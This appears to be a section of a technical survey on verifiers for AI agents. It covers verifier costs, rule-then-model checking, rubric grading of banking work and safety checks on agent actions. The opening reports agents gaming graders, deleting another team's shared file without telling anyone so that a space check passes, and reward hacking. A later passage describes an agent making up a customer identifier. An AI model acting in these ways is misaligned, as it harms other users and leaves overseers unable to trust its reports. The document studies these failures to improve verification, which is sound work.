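Agents have gamed graders, and NIST, the US standards institute, used human reviewers to confirm cases of successful cheating in past evaluations. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 current models, it measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

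The rates below differ greatly between models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists most of them, and the Gemini 4 Neon figure comes from Gray Swan.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
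| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. A verifier that measured only the free space would have accepted the run.

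Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each case counts as cheating. With only 25 scenarios, the exact percentages may not carry over to other work. The gap between 1% and 60% is still too wide to dismiss, and it matters when choosing a verifier. A verifier's error rate on honest mistakes may be a fair guide for an agent that rarely cheats, but it could badly understate false acceptances for one that cheats in half its runs.

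## Measurements of cost, and of cheap and expensive checks combined

A verifier takes work to build, computing power to run and time to return a result, and it can reject correct work. Researchers have measured these drawbacks unevenly, mostly for mathematics and for checks by language models.

### The four costs

Token-matching checks are the cheapest to run. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a comparison of tools that detect faulty citations, rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per citation. A single call to a language model cost about a hundred times as much, and agents cost two to five times more than that without a matching gain in accuracy. The cheapest tool, which looks up only a citation's DOI (a permanent identifier), detected 57% of the easiest faults but only 9% to 12% of the harder ones.

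Prices differ just as much between models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that outputs a verdict with a probability instead of text. Their accuracy on 495 human-labelled claims was statistically indistinguishable, but GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much. For symbolic checkers, earlier sections give times instead of prices, ranging from 132 milliseconds for a typical counterexample program to 28 minutes on 80 processor threads for Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean.

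Building a checker takes different work in each family. A fine-tuned checker needs labels. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 638,000 answers labelled by language models and trained their checker on 159,000 of them. A symbolic checker needs a specification, and formalising policies for the *Soteria* project took a few hours per benchmark. Repairing a faulty specification can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. None of these studies measured how long it takes to write a matching rule.

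A cheaper tool is not always faster. *HALLMARK* ranks its tools by price, delay and false alarms, and gets three different orders. The tool-using checker AgentV-RL takes 323 seconds per candidate, which may be acceptable for an overnight job but not for a customer waiting for a refund.

Rejecting correct answers can cost more than running the check. Suppose each attempt costs $1, half of all attempts are correct, and a rule that is free to run never accepts a wrong answer. By the retry formula, an accepted answer costs $2.15 on average if the rule accepts 93% of correct answers, as Math-Verify did in mathematics, and $4.26 if it accepts 47%, as Math-Verify did on general science questions.

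### A rule first, then a model

One way to recover lost work is to apply a rule first and have a model check only the answers that the rule rejects. Suppose an agent gives 60 correct and 40 wrong answers.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, on all 100 answers | 50 of 60 | 1 of 40 |
| Model, on the 49 rejected answers | 7 of 10 | 3 of 39 |
| Both stages together | 57 of 60 | 4 of 40 |

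The model recovers seven correct answers and reads only half of the batch. It cannot undo the rule's one false acceptance, because it never sees that answer, and it adds three of its own. Let a₁ and f₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the rule accepts, and a₂ and f₂ the shares that the model accepts among the rule's rejections. The combined rates are:

- correct answers accepted: a = a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂
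- wrong answers accepted: f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂

Adding the model cannot lower either rate. In the example, it raises J (the difference a − f, which scales the training signal) from 0.81 to 0.85, but it lowers the ratio a/f, which determines the accuracy of a retry loop, from 33 to 9.5. A second stage can therefore help in training but make a live agent's accepted answers less reliable.

Combining checks works best when the rule-based check is strict. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of 400 mathematical responses found that a strict symbolic check made no false acceptances but rejected some correct answers. A model with 8 billion parameters gave credit for unfinished work.

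Huang and colleagues measured the combination on fixed answers before they used it in training. Adding a small reasoning model to Math-Verify raised average recall by about 3 points, and precision stayed just above 98%. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. The result depended on Math-Verify, because the model alone accepted only 76% of correct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models overthink some easy cases.

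In training, this combination raised the average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3 and took 25.7% more time. A run lasted about three days on 32 processors, so the extra time was roughly 15 to 18 hours. The gap did not close with further training, which suggests that the rule alone could not have caught up if it had been given those extra hours. However, the reward hacking described earlier also occurred in a two-stage design, with the fine-tuned checker as the second stage.

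### TinyV

Xu and colleagues used two language models to recheck 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had rejected. In 38.5% of cases, both models marked the answer correct, and a manual review of 200 of these cases found one mistake. Early in a training run, Prime Verifier found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the language models. GRPO learns nothing from a problem with no accepted attempt, so Prime Verifier's errors made about one problem in seven useless for training at that stage.

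TinyV, a fine-tuned checker with 1.5 billion parameters, reads only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one Qwen model and 2.8 for another, and made each training step 6% longer. Training with a version of TinyV that reasons before giving its verdict produced similar results but took 53.7 hours, compared with 18.7 hours for the version that gives its verdict immediately. The checker in Huang and colleagues' experiment also reasons first, which may explain much of the difference between TinyV's 6% and that checker's 25.7%.

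Most of the improvement came from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, whose 250 questions all have a correct answer that Prime Verifier rejects. The two models' scores there rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points, while their average gains on the other three benchmarks were 0.2 and 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues graded those three with Prime Verifier, which may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV. They also chose training questions on which the rule was known to fail, so training on a more ordinary set would probably produce smaller gains.

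Gupta and Joshi point out that the study does not report TinyV's false acceptance rate. Without that rate, a developer cannot tell whether J improved by as much as the recovered answers suggest, or whether the model could exploit TinyV's errors in a longer run.

A variant that needs less compute uses the second stage only to estimate how often the rule is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small model and adjusts the training signal for the estimated false rejection rate. In a test where the rule rejected certain formats, the adjustment raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

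### When the cheap check can also accept

The rule-first design relies on a first stage that rarely accepts wrong work. The system in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* instead keeps the cheap model's verdict, positive or negative, whenever that model is confident, and sends only the remaining claims to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra therefore cannot correct the cheap model's confident mistakes. The combined system accepted 19.22% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.14% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

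If a check's errors are mainly false acceptances, as with a search for "54.04" in the agent's message, a second check should examine what the first one accepted. A model or database query that examines only the messages containing "54.04" can catch refunds that never happened. Adding the second check cannot raise the false acceptance rate, but it can reject more correct work.

### What it costs to grade open-ended work

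Many tasks have no rule that could serve as a first stage. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers on 24 investment-banking tasks whose results are spreadsheets, slides and reports. Two bankers judged whether the agent's work met each of the rubrics' 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

The study's main score is F1 for the unmet criteria. If P is the share of criteria reported as unmet that really are unmet, and R is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier reports, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A verifier that reported every criterion as unmet would score 0.504. The table compares Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, with Archipelago, an existing verifier. One pass covers all 24 tasks.

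| Verifier | Model | F1 | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.847 | $7.58 |
| Gandalf | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| Archipelago | GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.742 | $20.78 |
| Archipelago | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |
| Archipelago | GPT-5.4 | 0.765 | $144.64 |

The agents' work on the 24 tasks cost $14.36, so several of these configurations cost more than the work they checked. Archipelago is expensive partly because it makes a separate model call for each criterion. Gandalf grades about 51 criteria in one session and can reuse what it has already read. With Gemini 3 Flash, smaller batches improved Gandalf's F1 only up to a point. It scored 0.880 for $25.72 with 16 criteria per session, and 0.870 for $71.85 with 4.

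Accuracy also depended on what the verifier had to do. The next table gives error rates for six of the study's nine capabilities. AutoRubric, a third verifier, reads the record of the agent's run but cannot open the finished files.

| What the criterion requires | Share of criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a figure to its source | 16.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
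| Find the required sections and files | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Recalculate a figure | 21.2% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| Apply accounting conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Trace a value across files | 9.2% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Judge layout and style | 16.5% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% |

The verifiers did best on the first two kinds of criterion, which ordinary code could often check. Moving those criteria to code would therefore save money but remove few errors.

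Which cheap verifier is best depends on where the evidence is recorded. On a second set of tasks, in which agents sent messages and managed calendars, Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8% because it judges from a snapshot of the files. AutoRubric, which could read the tool calls, erred on 7.6% of criteria and cost $1.43 per pass. Gandalf erred on 5.3% and cost $7.68. Both comparisons use only one run for each of 24 tasks, and the second dataset is private, so they are better evidence about how costs arise than about which product is best.

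### When it pays to decline an answer

A verifier can also increase its precision by certifying only some answers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Theoria on science and mathematics questions. One model rewrites a solution as small steps, each with a justification, and other models judge the steps. After a limited number of repairs, the system certifies the answer or declines to. Theoria does not use a proof assistant, so certification is still a prediction that the answer is correct.

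The table converts the results of its strongest configuration into numbers per 100 attempts. "First answer" means the agent returns its initial answer without verification.

| Benchmark | Correct: first answer | Correct: certified | Wrong: first answer | Wrong: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3 | 30.7 | 43.7 | 4.3 |
| AIME-2025 | 48.9 | 20.0 | 51.1 | 1.1 |
| MATH-500 | 96.7 | 85.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

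On GPQA, certification removed about 39 wrong answers and lost about 26 correct ones. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it removed 2 wrong answers and lost 11 correct ones. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a declined one scores 0 and a wrong one scores −w. If we ignore the resources used by the check, certification raises the total score when w is larger than the ratio of correct answers lost to wrong answers removed. This threshold is 0.65 for GPQA and 0.58 for AIME-2025, but nearly 6 for MATH-500. The AIME-2025 figure is based on only 19 certified answers.

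Theoria used 44,761 output tokens per problem on GPQA, about as many as generating eight fresh answers. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues sampled eight answers and returned the most common one only when enough of them agreed. When each method answered 35% of the questions, voting was right on 82.9% of those it answered and Theoria on 87.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the study does not show that step checking is more accurate than voting. With 30 samples and 1.57 times Theoria's total tokens, voting answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of those.

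Many declines were unrelated to the quality of the answer. In a diagnostic run with a weaker configuration, 52 of the 88 problems that finished without a crash never reached a judge because the system could not rewrite the solution in a valid form. A better rewriting step might recover much of the lost work without changing the judges.

Unlike voting, Theoria also returns its steps. But when another language model audited the certified solutions without seeing the answer key, it rejected 25 of the 105 that had correct final answers. No human has determined whether Theoria or the auditing model was right about those 25.

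### The "verifier tax" on agents that act

When an agent changes records or moves money, rejecting an action creates more work than discarding an answer, because the agent has to find another way to finish the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax*, using *τ-bench*'s airline and shop tasks. Their study is the original source of the first section's figure of 94% of unsafe actions stopped.

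A prompted verifier checked each proposed action before the software ran it. If the verifier rejected the action, the agent received an explanation and could revise it. After a third rejection, the software ran the last proposal anyway. The same model acted as planner, agent and verifier. The table compares the plain agent with the version whose verifier had the domain's safety rules.

| Model and tasks | Safe success: plain | Safe success: verified | Unsafe success: plain | Unsafe success: verified | Tokens used |
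|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.0 times |

The plain agents almost never succeeded safely either, so the verifier did not cause the low rates, but it mostly did not improve them. Some of the extra tokens come from a planning step that the verified version also adds.

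Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop tasks involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup worked, and the run counted as a success.

Sah and colleagues conclude that the verifier recognises violations well but the agents cannot recover. Their data only partly support this. Only 28 runs reached the third rejection, so forced acceptance cannot explain the large number of unsafe successes. The verifier must have let many violations through, and the 94% figure probably overstates the share it caught. They acknowledge that this kind of verifier has difficulty distinguishing identifiers that came from a tool from those that were made up.

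Recovery worked in some cases. When one agent tried to change a flight without checking the passenger's identity, the verifier identified the missing check, and the agent asked for the details and finished the task safely. Dantas and colleagues give the overall finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on this one study. Both models are small, and stronger agents may recover more often.

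### Which check to run first

If a candidate must pass every check, the order of the checks affects only the cost. Suppose two independent checks cost c₁ and c₂ per candidate and reject shares r₁ and r₂ of the candidates. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ per candidate on average, which is less than the reverse order when c₁/r₁ is less than c₂/r₂. A check that costs 0.1 cents and rejects 20% of candidates should therefore run before one that costs 40 cents and rejects 50%. The average cost is then 32.1 cents instead of about 40.

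The order matters more when a later check can overturn an earlier one. None of these studies compared complete sequences of checks, but their figures favour a different order for each kind of task:

- **With a reference answer:** a strict rule should decide first, and a small fine-tuned checker that answers without reasoning should read only the rejections. The developer should measure the checker's false acceptances on those rejections. If wrong answers are costly in live use, the rule's verdict should stand unless a person reviews the answers that the checker recovers.
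- **With a formal specification:** parsing and type checks should run first, followed by tests, solvers or proof checking. A model should not overturn a rejection by a sound and complete checker. Its time is better spent on comparing the specification with the original request, which the developer needs to do only once per specification. Candidates on which the checker times out can go to a model or a person.
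- **With neither:** code should check the parts that have exact rules, such as required files and totals. A model with access to the evidence should then judge the remaining criteria in batches. If the answers are short enough to compare, the developer should test voting before paying for step-by-step checks. Before an irreversible action, a program should also confirm that every identifier came from the user or an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues propose a similar check for made-up identifiers but have not tested it.
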